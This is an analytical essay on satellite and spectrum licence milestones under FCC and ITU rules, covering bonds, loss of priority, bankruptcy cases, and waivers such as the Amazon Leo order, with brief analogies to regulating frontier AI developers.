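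The new rules, Part 100, therefore have two timetables. An operator in a processing round keeps the old dates, and an operator outside one gets the ITU's intervals. For a constellation of 1,584 satellites the requirements are:

| Years since the clock started | ITU, and FCC licences outside processing rounds | FCC licences in a processing round |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Nothing | 50% (792) |
| 7 | 1 satellite | No new requirement |
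| 9 | 10% (158) | 100% (1,584) |
| 12 | 50% (792) | Already complete |
| 14 | 100% (1,584) | Already complete |

An operator that has asked for priority must complete its whole system by the date when an operator without priority must have completed only a tenth of its own. SpaceX wanted the FCC to apply both timetables in processing rounds. The FCC refused because operators in those rounds already have to meet the earlier dates and also report to the ITU.

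Outside processing rounds, the FCC's intervals now match the ITU's, but the deadlines usually differ because the ITU counts from the date it receives the filing and the FCC from the date it grants the licence. If an operator's filing reaches the ITU in 2027 and the FCC grants the licence in 2029, the first satellite is due in 2034 under the ITU's rules and in 2036 under the FCC's. The ITU's last milestone falls in 2041 and the FCC's in 2043. The operator must meet both sets of deadlines, so in practice the ITU's dates bind it first.

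Licensees send their evidence directly to the FCC. For the first satellite outside a processing round, the operator must notify the FCC that it has been operating as authorized for 90 days in a row. After each later deadline, the operator has 15 days to demonstrate compliance or admit in writing that it missed the deadline. The same milestones apply to foreign systems that the FCC allows to serve American customers.

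The FCC also proposed abolishing the five-year milestone for geostationary satellites, but kept it. Astranis and Viasat, which operate such satellites, were among those who opposed the change, arguing that companies would tie up orbital positions to keep competitors out. The deadline binds Astranis and Viasat too, but a company that intends to launch loses little by it and gains a chance at the positions of those that don't.

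It set no milestones for spacecraft on short missions with changing trajectories, such as those that service other satellites. These spacecraft need frequencies only during the mission, so their owners have little spectrum to warehouse.

### When the clock starts

The FCC can issue a conditional grant to a company whose application is incomplete. For example, the company may still have to finish coordinating with other operators or show how it will limit orbital debris. It can go ahead with its system but can't operate it until the FCC gives final authorization.

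Under Part 100, the milestone clock starts with the conditional grant. Suppose a company in a processing round receives a conditional grant in March 2027 and takes two years to produce an acceptable debris plan. Half of its constellation is still due in early 2033, four years after the final authorization. If the clock started at the final authorization, the deadline would move to 2035, and further delays in the paperwork would push it back again. The company would then have a reason to leave its application unfinished while it looked for money.

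The FCC argues that a conditional grant gives a company enough certainty to start work, and that its holder should not get more time than a company with a full licence. This is fair where the company controls the delay. It is harder on a company waiting for a rival to agree to coordination, which must either order satellites before it knows the terms on which it may use them or lose part of its six years.

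Part 100 also prevents operators from gaining time by enlarging their constellations. An operator that later wins permission to add satellites must deploy them by the dates in the original grant.

The FCC adopted Part 100 in July 2026, but adoption alone did not bring the rules into force. New FCC rules normally take effect some time after they appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and new reporting duties usually also need approval from the White House budget office. Until Part 100 takes effect, Part 25 and its six- and nine-year deadlines continue to apply to constellations inside and outside processing rounds.

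### A licence tied to the ITU's milestone

A national regulator can also use the ITU's milestones as conditions of its own licence. Liechtenstein did this for 3ECOM-1 and 3ECOM-3, the filings that Open Cosmos wants to use. In January 2026, Liechtenstein's Office for Communications granted rights to the frequencies in its *Decision on provisional frequency allocation in favour of Mountain Ridge AG* (2026) and approved their transfer to two companies in Spain, one of them Open Cosmos's European subsidiary. The rights are provisional until the system reaches the ITU's 50 per cent stage and completes international coordination. They extend only as far as the rights that Liechtenstein itself obtains through the ITU.

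This decision concerned one applicant, and other licences in Liechtenstein may carry different terms. Relying on the ITU's timetable spares a small regulator the work of designing and checking its own, but it also makes the national licence depend on ITU decisions. De Selding reported in *ITU board wants more details before accepting deadline extension for Open Cosmos* that the board declined to grant the extra year at its meeting in June and July 2026 and asked for more information about Open Cosmos's work on the project. While the request was open, the company could not know how much of the constellation its Liechtenstein licence would cover.

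### Build-out duties on mobile licences

American mobile carriers face similar duties. The FCC sells most mobile licences at auction, and each one gives the winner exclusive use of certain frequencies in a territory. If the winner builds nothing, no one else can serve residents on those frequencies. Unlike a satellite operator with an ITU filing, a carrier has paid for its licence, but paying does not oblige it to build. It may prefer to hold the spectrum until the value rises.

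The FCC counts satellites, but for carriers it sets targets for the share of the territory or population covered, because the number of masts is a poor guide to who gets a signal. It used both kinds of target for the 700 MHz licences it auctioned in 2008. Holders of many of the smaller licences had to cover 35 per cent of the land area by an interim date and 70 per cent by the end of the term. Holders of the large regional licences had to cover 40 per cent of the population and then 75 per cent.

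Whether a target counts people or land greatly affects what a carrier builds. If 60 per cent of a territory's people live in a city that takes up 2 per cent of its land, a carrier that covers only the city meets the 40 per cent population target but falls far short of the 35 per cent area target. Area targets lead carriers to build in the countryside, where each new customer costs more to gain. Regulators who wanted milestones for frontier AI would also have to decide what to count, and developers would build towards whatever the regulators chose.

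In later auctions the FCC mostly set population targets and allowed more time. Carriers with 600 MHz licences must cover 40 per cent of the population within six years and 75 per cent within twelve. In the 3.7 GHz band, which carriers use for 5G, the standard targets are 45 per cent within eight years and 80 per cent within twelve. Even the final targets leave a quarter of residents without guaranteed service in the 600 MHz band and a fifth in the 3.7 GHz band.

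To prove compliance, a carrier files a notice with coverage maps within 15 days of the deadline. It usually produces the maps with software that predicts how far a signal will travel over the local terrain. Checking them thoroughly means sending people out with test equipment, so it is harder for the FCC to verify that a carrier covers 75 per cent of a population than that an operator has 792 satellites in orbit.

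## What is lost when a milestone is missed

An operator that misses a milestone can lose its whole right, which is a lapse. It can also have its number of satellites or its rank cut, which is a tightening and leaves it in business on worse terms. Forfeiting a bond costs the operator only money, and the FCC combines it with other penalties.

The table applies the rules to an invented constellation of 3,000 satellites whose operator falls behind. The operator has 200 satellites in orbit at the 10 per cent stage, when 300 are due, and 600 at the 50 per cent stage and afterwards.

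| Rule | Stage missed | In orbit | Satellites still authorized | Other loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITU | 10%, year 9 | 200 | 2,000 | None |
| ITU | 50%, year 12 | 600 | 1,200 | None |
| ITU | 100%, year 14 | 600 | 600 | None |
| Older FCC rule | 50%, year 6 | 600 | 600 | $5 million bond |
| New FCC rule, in a processing round | 50%, year 6 | 600 | 3,000 | Whole system moves to a later round |
| New FCC rule, in a processing round | 100%, year 9 | 600 | 600 | $7.78 million bond |
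| New FCC rule, outside a round | 10%, year 9 | 200 | 200 | None |
| New FCC rule, outside a round | 50%, year 12 | 600 | 600 | None |

The years are not directly comparable because the ITU and the FCC start counting from different dates. The last row applies only to an operator that passed the 10 per cent stage with at least 300 satellites. The operator in the example would already be down to 200.

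### Full lapse

An operator that builds nothing usually loses its rights, at the ITU as well as the FCC. Under Part 100, the FCC terminates a licence "without further notice to the licensee" if no authorized satellite is working at the first deadline. Rivals gain more from this penalty than from any other, because another company can apply for an empty geostationary position, and other constellations no longer have to share spectrum with the one that lapsed.

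A single working satellite prevents a constellation from lapsing. In a processing round, the operator of the 3,000 satellites loses its licence and a $10 million bond if it has nothing in orbit at year six. If it has one satellite working, it keeps permission for all 3,000 and loses only its rank.

### A smaller claim

Under the ITU's Resolution 35, an operator that misses the 10 per cent stage keeps a claim to at most ten times the number of satellites it has deployed. At the 50 per cent stage the limit is twice the number deployed, and at the last stage it is the number deployed. Each limit is the largest constellation for which the operator's deployed satellites would have met the target. The operator in the example, with 200 satellites, keeps a claim to 2,000 because 200 is 10 per cent of 2,000.

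A near miss therefore costs little. An operator with 299 satellites in place of the required 300 keeps a claim to 2,990.

The disadvantage is that rivals wait a long time for the claim to shrink. After the cut at year nine, a newcomer must still plan around 2,000 satellites, ten times as many as exist. After year twelve it must plan around twice as many as exist, and the claim doesn't match the actual fleet until year fourteen. If OneWeb missed the 50 per cent milestone, its present fleet would support a claim to a little over 1,200 satellites.

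The ITU's April 2025 table probably shows one such cut. O3B-C missed the 10 per cent stage, and a limit of ten times its 4 satellites would explain its listed total of 40. But the table still lists Canada's COMMSTELLATION, which has one satellite, at 118, when the same rule would limit it to ten. Rivals therefore cannot rely on the table to learn how large a claim they still face.

The FCC's cap is harsher. Under its older rule, a constellation operator that missed the 50 per cent stage at year six lost permission for every satellite not yet in orbit, though it could still replace satellites that failed. An operator with 1,499 of its 3,000 satellites in orbit, one short of the target, would have lost the other 1,501. Part 100 keeps the cap for operators outside processing rounds and applies it from the 10 per cent stage onwards.

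Amazon asked the FCC to adopt the ITU's multiples along with the ITU's dates, arguing they were more efficient to administer. The FCC refused, saying its existing rule was clear and predictable, that the loss "directly corresponds" to the number of satellites deployed, and that operators remain subject to the ITU's penalties anyway.

This explanation is weak. The loss under the ITU's rule also depends on the number deployed, and the FCC had adopted the ITU's dates partly so that companies could plan around one timetable. Because the penalties differ, an operator that misses the 10 per cent milestone with 200 satellites deployed keeps an international claim to 2,000 but American permission for only 200. The other 1,800 may be of little use to a company that depends on American customers.

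Cutting the size of a claim also does little to discourage inflated applications, which worried Viasat. Suppose a company wants 600 satellites but asks for 3,000 in case it finds more money. Capping it at 600 takes away only satellites it never expected to build, and in the meantime its rivals have had to allow for the full 3,000.

### A lower rank

For systems in processing rounds, the FCC has replaced the cap at the 50 per cent stage with a loss of priority. An operator that misses this milestone keeps its permission for the whole constellation, but its system moves to the round that is open on the date of the missed milestone. In the FCC's example, a system in the 2027 round has a licence dating from 1 July 2027 and a milestone on 30 June 2033. If it misses the milestone, it joins the 2033 round. If the deadline falls in November or December, when no round is open, the system joins the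 next year's round.

The main beneficiaries are the operators that applied in the 2028 to 2032 rounds. They used to have to protect the 2027 system from interference, but now it must protect them. The 2027 system now has the same rank as a new applicant in 2033, so the other systems from its original round also move ahead of it.

The demoted operator can keep operating and launching satellites on condition that it causes no interference to earlier-round systems and accepts any interference from them. To be freed from these conditions, it must reach agreement with those systems' operators or show the FCC that its system is compatible with theirs.

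The FCC called this approach "build-friendly". It reasoned that an operator expecting to miss the old target might stop spending, because a capped fleet could be too small to provide its service. Other operators might narrowly miss the target, sometimes for reasons beyond their control. The FCC also observed that the worst delays usually come before the first launch, so a company with part of its fleet in orbit may be well on the way to finishing.

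It compared the result to capping the operator and letting it immediately apply again for the rest. But under the older rule, the 600 satellites already in orbit would have kept their original rank, and only the new application for 2,400 would have gone to the back. Under the new rule, all 3,000 go to the back. An operator already serving customers with 600 satellites may have to change how it uses them to avoid interfering with systems that previously had to protect its own.

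Amazon asked the FCC to lower the rank of only the satellites that an operator had not built by the deadline. The FCC declined, saying that ending permission for undeployed satellites at the final milestone was still an appropriate remedy. That does not explain why working satellites should lose rank three years before the final milestone.

SpaceX had also proposed penalizing only the undeployed satellites. They would have stayed on the licence but lost all processing-round status, and the operator would have forfeited its remaining bond. Amazon opposed this, warning that it could discourage investment and add cost and complexity for little benefit.

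There is still a good argument for lowering the whole system's priority. Cutting a constellation from 3,000 satellites to 600 makes interference less frequent, but the operator keeps its equal share of the band whenever interference occurs, so lowering its priority helps rivals more. The lower priority also makes an inflated application risky, because a company that asks for 3,000 satellites and builds 600 loses the priority it would have kept by asking for 600.

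However, the loss of rank is temporary. The ten-year limit on priority runs from the first licence in a round, and the FCC does not restart it when it demotes a system. If the first licence in the 2027 round also dates from July 2027, the demoted system must protect earlier rounds only until July 2037, about four years after it missed the milestone.

The final milestone comes before then, at year nine. If the operator still has only 600 satellites, the FCC caps it at 600, as under the older rule. An operator that completes its constellation must afterwards keep at least half of the authorized number working, or it loses permission for the satellites not in orbit.

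### Forfeited money

A bond gives a company that is losing interest in its licence a reason to build or to give the licence up. It can also discourage companies from applying. If the operator defaults, the money goes to the US Treasury, and rivals that spent years planning around the missing satellites receive nothing.

Under Part 25, a constellation operator's bond grows with time. The formula is

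A = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D/2192

where A is the amount owed and D is the number of days since the FCC granted the licence, up to 2,192, or six years. The bond starts at $1 million, reaches $3 million after three years and stops at $5 million. For a geostationary satellite it rises from $1 million to $3 million over five years. According to the FCC (2025), a constellation operator defaults if it misses the 50 per cent stage or surrenders its licence before reaching it.

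Boeing gave up its licence for a 147-satellite constellation less than two years after approval and paid $2.2 million, as Klotz reported in *Boeing Relinquishes License For LEO Broadband Constellation*. The formula gives that amount after about 660 days. If Boeing had kept the licence and missed the six-year deadline, it would have owed $5 million.

The FCC had also enforced bonds before it adopted the rising formula. One company surrendered its licence for a geostationary broadcasting satellite and asked for its bond back, arguing that it had met the first two milestones. The FCC (2015) found that the company had met neither and owed the full $3 million.

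The rising bond was meant to make speculators surrender their licences early, but the FCC concluded that it did not do this "particularly well" and that the low starting amount made speculative applications easier. The bond rises by about $670,000 a year, which is small for a company hoping to sell a large constellation or find investors for it. By the time the bond reaches $5 million, the company has held up its rivals for six years.

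Part 100 reverses the direction. An operator in a processing round must post its $10 million bond within 30 days of the grant, or the licence becomes void. The amount then falls as satellites go up:

B = $10,000,000 − $10,000,000 × D/(0.9A)

Here B is the bond, D is the number of satellites deployed and A is the number authorized. If 3,000 satellites are authorized, the bond reaches zero when 2,700 (0.9A) are deployed. With 600 in orbit, it is $7.78 million, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The operator forfeits that sum if it gives up the licence or still has only 600 satellites at year nine. It does not forfeit the sum for missing the 50 per cent stage, because it has working satellites.

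The FCC chose to release the bond once 90 per cent of the constellation was in orbit, so that an operator could stop slightly short of the full number without paying. The satellite operator SES wanted to keep the older rule, which released the bond at 50 per cent, arguing that waiting for 90 would punish companies that never complete their constellations. The think tank TechFreedom proposed halving the bond at 10 per cent and ending it at 50 per cent, to help companies that run short of money before their constellation is large enough to earn any. The FCC accepted that several formulas could be reasonable and chose a simple one.

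The FCC had originally proposed a bond that grew with the size of the constellation. Amazon calculated that a system of 15,000 satellites would have needed a $135 million bond under that plan. SpaceX supported a flat amount, arguing that every licensee in a round receives equal rights. The FCC agreed, adding that it did not want the bond to influence the size of the constellation a company chose to build.

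A flat bond affects small constellations much more than large ones. In a constellation of 3,000 satellites, each satellite launched reduces the bond by about $3,700, far too little to influence when a company launches it. In a constellation of 30, the reduction is about $370,000. The FCC expects these reductions to speed up deployment, and they may do so for small operators. For the largest operators, the possible loss of rank is a stronger reason to build on time.

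The FCC is abolishing bonds outside processing rounds, including for geostationary satellites. SES objected that a geostationary operator could then keep others out of an orbital position and face little penalty for missing its milestone. Astranis replied that the cost of building a satellite and the annual regulatory fees already deter warehousing, and that bonds tie up the capital of new companies. A geostationary operator that misses its deadline will still lose its licence, but it will have had five years of exclusive rights without putting up a bond.

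### When bankruptcy law blocks a lapse

Even when a licence is written to lapse automatically, another law may prevent it from lapsing. This happened to the FCC in a dispute over mobile licences that reached the US Supreme Court in 2003.

NextWave, a mobile start-up, won 63 licences in an auction for small businesses with bids of about $4.74 billion. The FCC let the winners pay in instalments, but under the terms of each licence, failure to pay on time would result in "automatic cancellation". A bankruptcy court later found that the licences were worth only about $1 billion by the time the FCC issued them. NextWave filed for bankruptcy in June 1998 and missed the deadline to resume payments that October.

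NextWave later offered to pay the remaining $4.3 billion in one sum. The FCC objected that the licences had been cancelled automatically when the company missed the deadline, and announced a new auction. In January 2001 the FCC resold the licences to competitors for more than $16 billion, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC v. NextWave*.

The Supreme Court ruled for NextWave by eight votes to one. American bankruptcy law forbids a government body to revoke a bankrupt company's licence solely because the company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can discharge. The FCC argued that it had a regulatory reason for cancelling the licences, and that a condition on a licence was not an ordinary debt. Scalia (2003), in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*, rejected both arguments for the majority. He reasoned that the missed payment triggered the cancellation, so the FCC's motive was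 irrelevant, and that "a debt is a debt" even when a regulator makes payment a condition of the licence. He added that nothing in the auction law required the FCC to sell licences on credit or to cancel them when a buyer defaulted.

Stevens (2003) agreed with the outcome but found the law less clear. He pointed out that Congress had exempted licences for dealers in perishable commodities from the ban, and thought the public interest in cancelling spectrum licences promptly was probably greater than in cancelling those. UPI (2003) reported that the ruling cost the government the billions it could have received from the new auction.

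*NextWave* limits when a licence can lapse over unpaid debts. A missed construction deadline is different, because the company has broken a condition but does not owe the government money. An American law that cancelled a bankrupt AI developer's authorization over an unpaid licence fee could therefore conflict with this ruling. A law that cancelled it for failing to deliver safety evidence would be easier to defend, though bankruptcy could still delay the cancellation.

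FiberTower's case shows how long that delay can last. The company held licences covering areas with more than 300 million people and had until 1 June 2012 to show that it was providing substantial service. It filed for bankruptcy that July and asked the court to stop the FCC from terminating the licences. In *FiberTower Network Services Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2012), the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Texas held that the automatic freeze on actions against a bankrupt company's property did not apply, because the FCC was enforcing its own rules.

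But FiberTower's right to contest the termination was also part of its property. To protect that right, the judge barred the FCC from giving the licences to anyone else until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FCC failed to get permission to appeal against the injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *FiberTower Injunction Raises Fresh Questions*.

Later in 2012 the FCC ruled that FiberTower had missed the requirement for 689 licences, and over the next two years it rejected two challenges from the company. In 2015 an appeals court accepted the FCC's view that the company could not provide substantial service without building something, but sent the case back because the FCC had overlooked statements that FiberTower had built facilities under 42 of the licences.

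FiberTower and the FCC settled in January 2018 (FCC, *FiberTower Spectrum Holdings LLC*, 2018). FiberTower, which AT&T had agreed to buy a year earlier, gave up all its licences in one band and some in another, and agreed to pay $27 million. The FCC reinstated the rest and gave the company until June 2024 to build, twelve years after the deadline it had missed.

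## Extensions and waivers

FiberTower gained its twelve years by going to court, but most companies that fall behind ask the regulator for an extension or a waiver. An extension moves the deadline later, while a waiver keeps the deadline but exempts one company from a rule or from the penalty for breaking it. A company can base either request on force majeure, an event outside its control that prevents it from performing, though the FCC also accepts other grounds.

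Regulators find it hard to refuse extensions and waivers. They set milestones to get a service built, but by the time a large operator misses one, it may have spent billions and be closer than any rival to providing that service. Enforcing the penalty would then delay the service. Operators know that the more they have spent, the less they need to fear the penalty. An AI regulator that set milestones would have the same difficulty enforcing them.

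### What the FCC asks for

The tests for an extension appear in the FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026), the June order on Amazon's broadband constellation, Amazon Leo. An operator must submit a verified statement that either describes specific unforeseen circumstances beyond its control or identifies "unique and overriding public interest concerns". The reason given must justify the precise length of time requested. For example, a rocket failure that caused a six-month delay would not justify a two-year extension.

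The FCC can waive any of its rules for good cause, which requires special circumstances and that departing from the rule serve the public better than applying it. The FCC may consider hardship, fairness and whether a waiver would carry out the policy more effectively. Courts also require it to explain the special circumstances, so that it treats similar companies alike and others know what to expect. In 1969 a federal appeals court linked the FCC's freedom to govern by general rules to having a "safety valve" for unusual cases.

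When it applies these tests to milestones, the FCC considers whether the operator has finished the design, how many satellites are working, how much the operator has invested and how likely it is to meet the final deadline. It also expects the operator to have tried to reduce the delay. In 2023 the FCC gave Space Norway one more year because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen when the company got its licence.

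A shortage of rockets is harder to classify. In July 2026 Amazon asked the FCC to state in Part 100 that launch delays could justify an extension. The FCC kept the old extension test and did not take up the request, saying it had not invited comments on the subject.

### Amazon Leo

The FCC licensed Amazon's constellation in July 2020. After a small reduction, the licence covered 3,232 satellites, with 1,616 (half) due by 30 July 2026 and the rest by 30 July 2029. On 30 January 2026, Amazon asked for two more years to reach the halfway point or, failing that, a waiver. It had launched 180 satellites and expected to have about 700 in orbit by the July 2026 deadline.

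Amazon blamed a "shortage in the near-term availability of launches", according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Seeks FCC Extension of Satellite Deadline, Lacks Rockets* (2026). Bad weather, technical faults and government missions with priority at the launch pads had delayed its flights. Its prototypes had also flown late, which delayed the final design and therefore mass production. Amazon told the FCC that it had spent more than $10 billion, switched launch companies, paid millions above contract prices to fly sooner and built up a factory that could make 30 satellites a week.

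The launch shortage was real. According to a trade association cited in Ex Terra JSC's *What This Means*, the world's rockets can carry about a fifth of the projected demand each year. But the shortage was probably foreseeable. A company that accepts a licence for more than 3,000 satellites and has to buy its launches from others takes on the risk that the rockets will be late.

The FCC avoided deciding that point by granting a waiver instead of an extension. It reasoned that moving the halfway deadline to July 2028 would leave only a year before the final one, and that reviewing Amazon's progress twice in a year would serve little purpose. It waived the cap that would have limited Amazon to the satellites working on 30 July 2026, and a rule that would have prevented Amazon from meeting the final milestone after missing the first. The 2029 deadline still applies, as does the cap if Amazon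 misses it.

In exchange, satellites that Amazon launches after 30 July 2026 temporarily lose the priority that came with Amazon's processing rounds. They regain it when half the constellation is working or on 30 March 2028 (twenty months after the deadline), whichever comes first. Amazon can shorten the twenty months to fifteen by certifying that it has built enough satellites to reach the halfway point and has bought the launches to carry them. The FCC may ask for documents or inspect the hardware.

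SpaceX opposed the request. It wanted the FCC to move the satellites that Amazon had not yet deployed to a new processing round, but did not ask it to stop Amazon from launching. SpaceX argued that operators plan on the assumption that the FCC will enforce milestones, so they expect a late rival's constellation to be capped at what it has in orbit, and every later satellite adds interference that they had no reason to plan for. It cited an earlier decision about Teledesic, a constellation that never got beyond one test satellite, in which the FCC had examined how a redesign would affect later applicants as well as existing ones. Dunstan (2026), in *When the Assembly Line Breaks Down*, a paper for TechFreedom, explains why the precedent matters. A capped operator that wants more satellites must normally apply for them and show that they would cause no additional interference to others in its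 round or to later applicants. A waiver gives it those satellites without that showing.

Amazon answered that Teledesic had changed its design, whereas Amazon was only late. The FCC agreed. It said that Amazon's conduct showed it intended to deploy, and that other operators should therefore have planned for the full constellation from the start.

That answer makes a milestone much less useful to rivals, who need a date after which they can stop planning around satellites that have not been launched. If they must plan for all 3,232 regardless, because the holder clearly intends to build them, they learn little from the deadline about any company that is spending money.

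The FCC said its conditions met SpaceX's objections. They are milder than what SpaceX proposed, and also milder than the rule the FCC adopted for everyone else less than seven weeks later:

| Treatment of a missed halfway milestone | Satellites Amazon may still launch | Rank of satellites already working | Rank of later satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 25 as written | Replacements only | Kept | None allowed |
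| SpaceX's proposal | All | Kept | Moved to a new round |
| June 2026 order | All | Kept | Lost until March 2028 at the latest |
| Part 100, adopted July 2026 | All | Moved to a later round | Moved to a later round |

The loss of priority also does Amazon little harm, because it ends on a fixed date even if Amazon launches nothing. It could help only operators that apply after Amazon's rounds, and a company that applies in the 2027 round is unlikely to have a working constellation by March 2028, when Amazon's priority returns. Amazon could regain priority earlier by building the missing 1,200 or so satellites, which would take about ten months at 30 a week, and most of them could still be in storage when it qualifies.

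The FCC was lenient mainly to promote competition. At the time of the order, SpaceX was the only company selling broadband from low orbit to American consumers, and a strict cap would have kept Amazon, its most advanced challenger, small. SpaceX was therefore asking the FCC to enforce a rule that protected its own position. It also sells Amazon some of the launches Amazon needs. SpaceX's argument about interference could still be right, but these two facts explain why the FCC, which wanted a second network, gave that argument limited weight.

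### The deadline and afterwards

Amazon's January forecast of 700 satellites was out of date by the time the FCC ruled, but the order repeated it without comment. *FCC Grants Amazon Leo Deadline Waiver* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) counted 331 in orbit in early June. *Success for Amazon LEO launch* (Forrester, 2026) put the total at 396 after a launch on 2 July. *Amazon Leo nears 400 satellites, initial service to begin this year* (Chen, 2026) reported the chief executive's statement that the network was approaching 400 the day after the deadline. Amazon reached the milestone date with about 396 satellites, a quarter of the number required and a little over half of what it had forecast six months earlier. The number that counted toward the milestone was probably lower, since the 29 launched in July needed several weeks to climb to their working orbit.

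Amazon also forfeited its bond by missing the deadline. It had not asked the FCC to waive the forfeiture, and the FCC declined to waive it on its own initiative. Under the old formula, the amount due six years after the grant is $5 million, or 0.05% of the $10 billion that Amazon said it had invested. Under the same formula, Theia, a satellite company in receivership, owed about $4.35 million by the FCC's day count, which was a real loss for its creditors. Amazon had already paid more than that to move its launches forward.

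The fleet then stopped growing for months. SatNews' *Amazon Navigates Launch Delays with Under 400 Satellites in Orbit* (2026) reported fewer than 400 satellites in orbit in early November, with the Vulcan rocket due to resume flights on the 13th. To finish by July 2029, Amazon would need to launch about 86 satellites a month, twice its average rate in the first half of 2026, so the FCC may well receive a second request.

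Meanwhile, Amazon has sought permission for new satellites faster than it has launched them. On 10 February 2026, eleven days after Amazon asked for relief, the FCC licensed two more Amazon systems totaling 4,504 satellites. Three days before the missed deadline, Jewett (2026) reported in *Amazon Leo Files for 5,105 Satellites in Globalstar Spectrum for D2D* that Amazon had applied for a third, which would connect directly to phones. In December Amazon (2026) announced a contract for 120 launches to carry these later generations. The contract is good evidence that Amazon intends to build them, but the launches start in 2029, too late to help the delayed constellation much.

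### How strict the FCC has been

In the Amazon order, the FCC wrote that it "has strictly enforced established milestone schedules", and cited decisions from 2000, 2007 and 2011. The 2000 decision is a poor example of strict enforcement. NetSat 28, which held a licence for a geostationary satellite, had to start construction by May 1998. The FCC found that the company had signed its construction contract about 18 months late and had never asked for more time, and declared the licence void. In May 2001, the FCC granted the company a waiver and reinstated the licence. Two competitors had objected that nobody could waive a condition of a licence that no longer existed, but the FCC found good cause for the waiver. A later licensee cited NetSat 28 as a precedent for getting more time.

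The 2011 decision, which concerned Spectrum Five's plan for two broadcasting satellites, is useful here mainly for its timetable. The FCC had required a construction contract within one year, a completed design review within two, the first satellite built within four and both satellites operating within six. Such a schedule lets the regulator act early, when the company has spent little and the public would lose little if the licence were revoked. The modern rule for constellations has no test before year six. When the FCC wrote that rule in 2017, it rejected proposals that would have had it judge construction again. The resulting rule is simpler, but the FCC now makes its first decision when the holder has either built nothing or already spent a great deal.

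The FCC was strict in other cases. Norris, the first company licensed in the Ka-band, a frequency range now widely used for satellite broadband, sought a waiver in the 1990s. It argued that regulatory delays had scared off investors and that a pioneer deserved a lower standard. According to the FCC, its staff rejected both the waiver and Norris's claim that it had met its milestones. ATCONTACT planned seven satellites but had not begun building the first by its milestone date. The FCC (2009) declared the whole authorization void and treated the company's pending requests for an extension and relief from its bond as moot. Final Analysis blamed its parent company's bankruptcy for its failure to launch its first two satellites, but the FCC (2015) refused to excuse the failure.

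None of these three companies had launched the satellites its milestones required, and no customers were waiting for their service when the FCC let their licences go. Amazon had hundreds of satellites in orbit. The difference in treatment is defensible, since progress is evidence that a holder isn't warehousing. But it also means that the FCC's record of strictness comes largely from companies whose licences could end with little consequence.

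Strict enforcement has had critics inside the FCC too. According to Via Satellite's *Caught Between A Milestone and A Hard Place* (2004), Commissioner Kevin Martin objected to the FCC's treatment of Globalstar, a satellite phone company. Globalstar had asked for an extension and, in case the FCC refused, for a chance to correct its construction contract. Martin thought the company was "being penalized for taking a more honest approach". A company that expects no leniency has good reason not to disclose problems with its contract.

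### Force majeure at the ITU

The ITU's Radio Regulations Board has less discretion than the FCC. It can extend the deadline for bringing a satellite into use in cases of force majeure, or when another satellite on the same rocket causes the delay. To qualify as force majeure, an event must be beyond the operator's control, and the operator must have been unable to foresee or avoid it. The event must also have made meeting the deadline impossible and actually caused the operator to miss it. The conditions do not include the service's value to the public.

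Amazon's case would fit this test badly. A general shortage of rockets makes launching slower and more expensive but not impossible, and SpaceX launched thousands of satellites during the same years.

The results of ITU leniency have been mixed. Canada's MULTUS system used its extra time to reach the 10 per cent milestone. Liechtenstein's two filings, which the ITU excused at the same milestone, then missed the 50 per cent milestone too. Open Cosmos, which now wants another year for them, took over the rights only five months before the first deadline it missed, so it can't easily claim that the deadline was unforeseen. The Board was right to ask for more evidence before granting the extra year, because Open Cosmos's rivals have already had to wait while the ITU excused one missed milestone.

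### EchoStar

A regulator can also reconsider an extension it has granted. In September 2024, FCC staff gave EchoStar, an American satellite and mobile company, more time to finish its mobile network in return for promises about coverage. In May 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC began reviewing whether EchoStar was meeting its obligations. It also invited comments on a small carrier's petition to reconsider the extension. SpaceX, which wanted access to some of EchoStar's frequencies, argued that EchoStar was barely using them.

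EchoStar withheld interest payments to its bondholders and said the uncertainty had frozen its investment decisions. In August it agreed to sell licences to AT&T for about $23 billion, and in September to sell others to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The FCC then ended its review.

No licence lapsed, but the threat moved a large amount of spectrum towards companies with plans for it. It was a quicker way to get frequencies used than FiberTower's years of litigation, but a weak deterrent, because a holder accused of leaving spectrum idle came away with contracts worth about $40 billion. It also made future extensions less valuable, because a company that accepts new conditions in exchange for more time, and borrows money on the strength of that deal, now has to consider that the next chairman may reopen it.

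### A million satellites

Amazon asked for relief six years into its licence, whereas SpaceX requested a waiver of the deployment milestones when it applied in January 2026 to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. SpaceX argued that it should get the waiver because it would send most of its data by laser and use radio frequencies without claiming protection from interference. Dunstan notes that the FCC accepted the application for filing on 4 February. This opened the application to public comment but left the waiver request undecided.

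Part 25 would require SpaceX to launch half of its proposed million satellites within six years of the grant, or more than 80,000 a year. SpaceX had fewer than 10,000 in orbit when it applied. No company could meet that schedule, so without a waiver the licence would be cut to the number of satellites SpaceX had launched by year six.

SpaceX's position is more consistent than it looks. It told the FCC that Amazon could keep launching if its late satellites lost their priority, and it offered to operate its own satellites without priority. If warehousing means holding a right that blocks others, a system that claims no protection does little warehousing. The FCC used the same reasoning in July when it relaxed milestones for systems outside processing rounds, but it did not remove them. Waiving the requirement altogether would leave a million satellites authorized for the whole licence term,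 and later applicants would have to guess how many to design around.

### Mercy and the rule

Dunstan believes that operators have "gamed" the system with extension requests. A company can file early to secure its rank, confident that it can get more time later. He notes that in 2017 the FCC wanted milestones to discourage oversized constellations "even if those applicants eventually provide substantial service to the public". In 2026, however, it excused Amazon largely because the company would eventually provide such service.

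It is less clear that Amazon gamed the rules. A company trying only to hold its place in the queue would not have spent $10 billion, and capping Amazon at 396 satellites would have wasted much of that money for the sake of consistency. A six-year deadline with no exceptions would also have ended Space Norway's plans because of a pandemic. A regulator needs to grant some relief if it sets demanding deadlines, because otherwise it would have to choose dates that even an unlucky company could meet.

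The damage comes from negotiating the terms afterwards with one company. Rivals could not have predicted in 2020 that if Amazon missed the halfway milestone by three quarters, it would pay $5 million and lose at most twenty months of priority on part of its fleet. The FCC also did not use the leverage it had. Amazon wanted licences for thousands more satellites, and making those depend on progress with the first constellation would have put pressure on Amazon without taking any working satellites away from customers.

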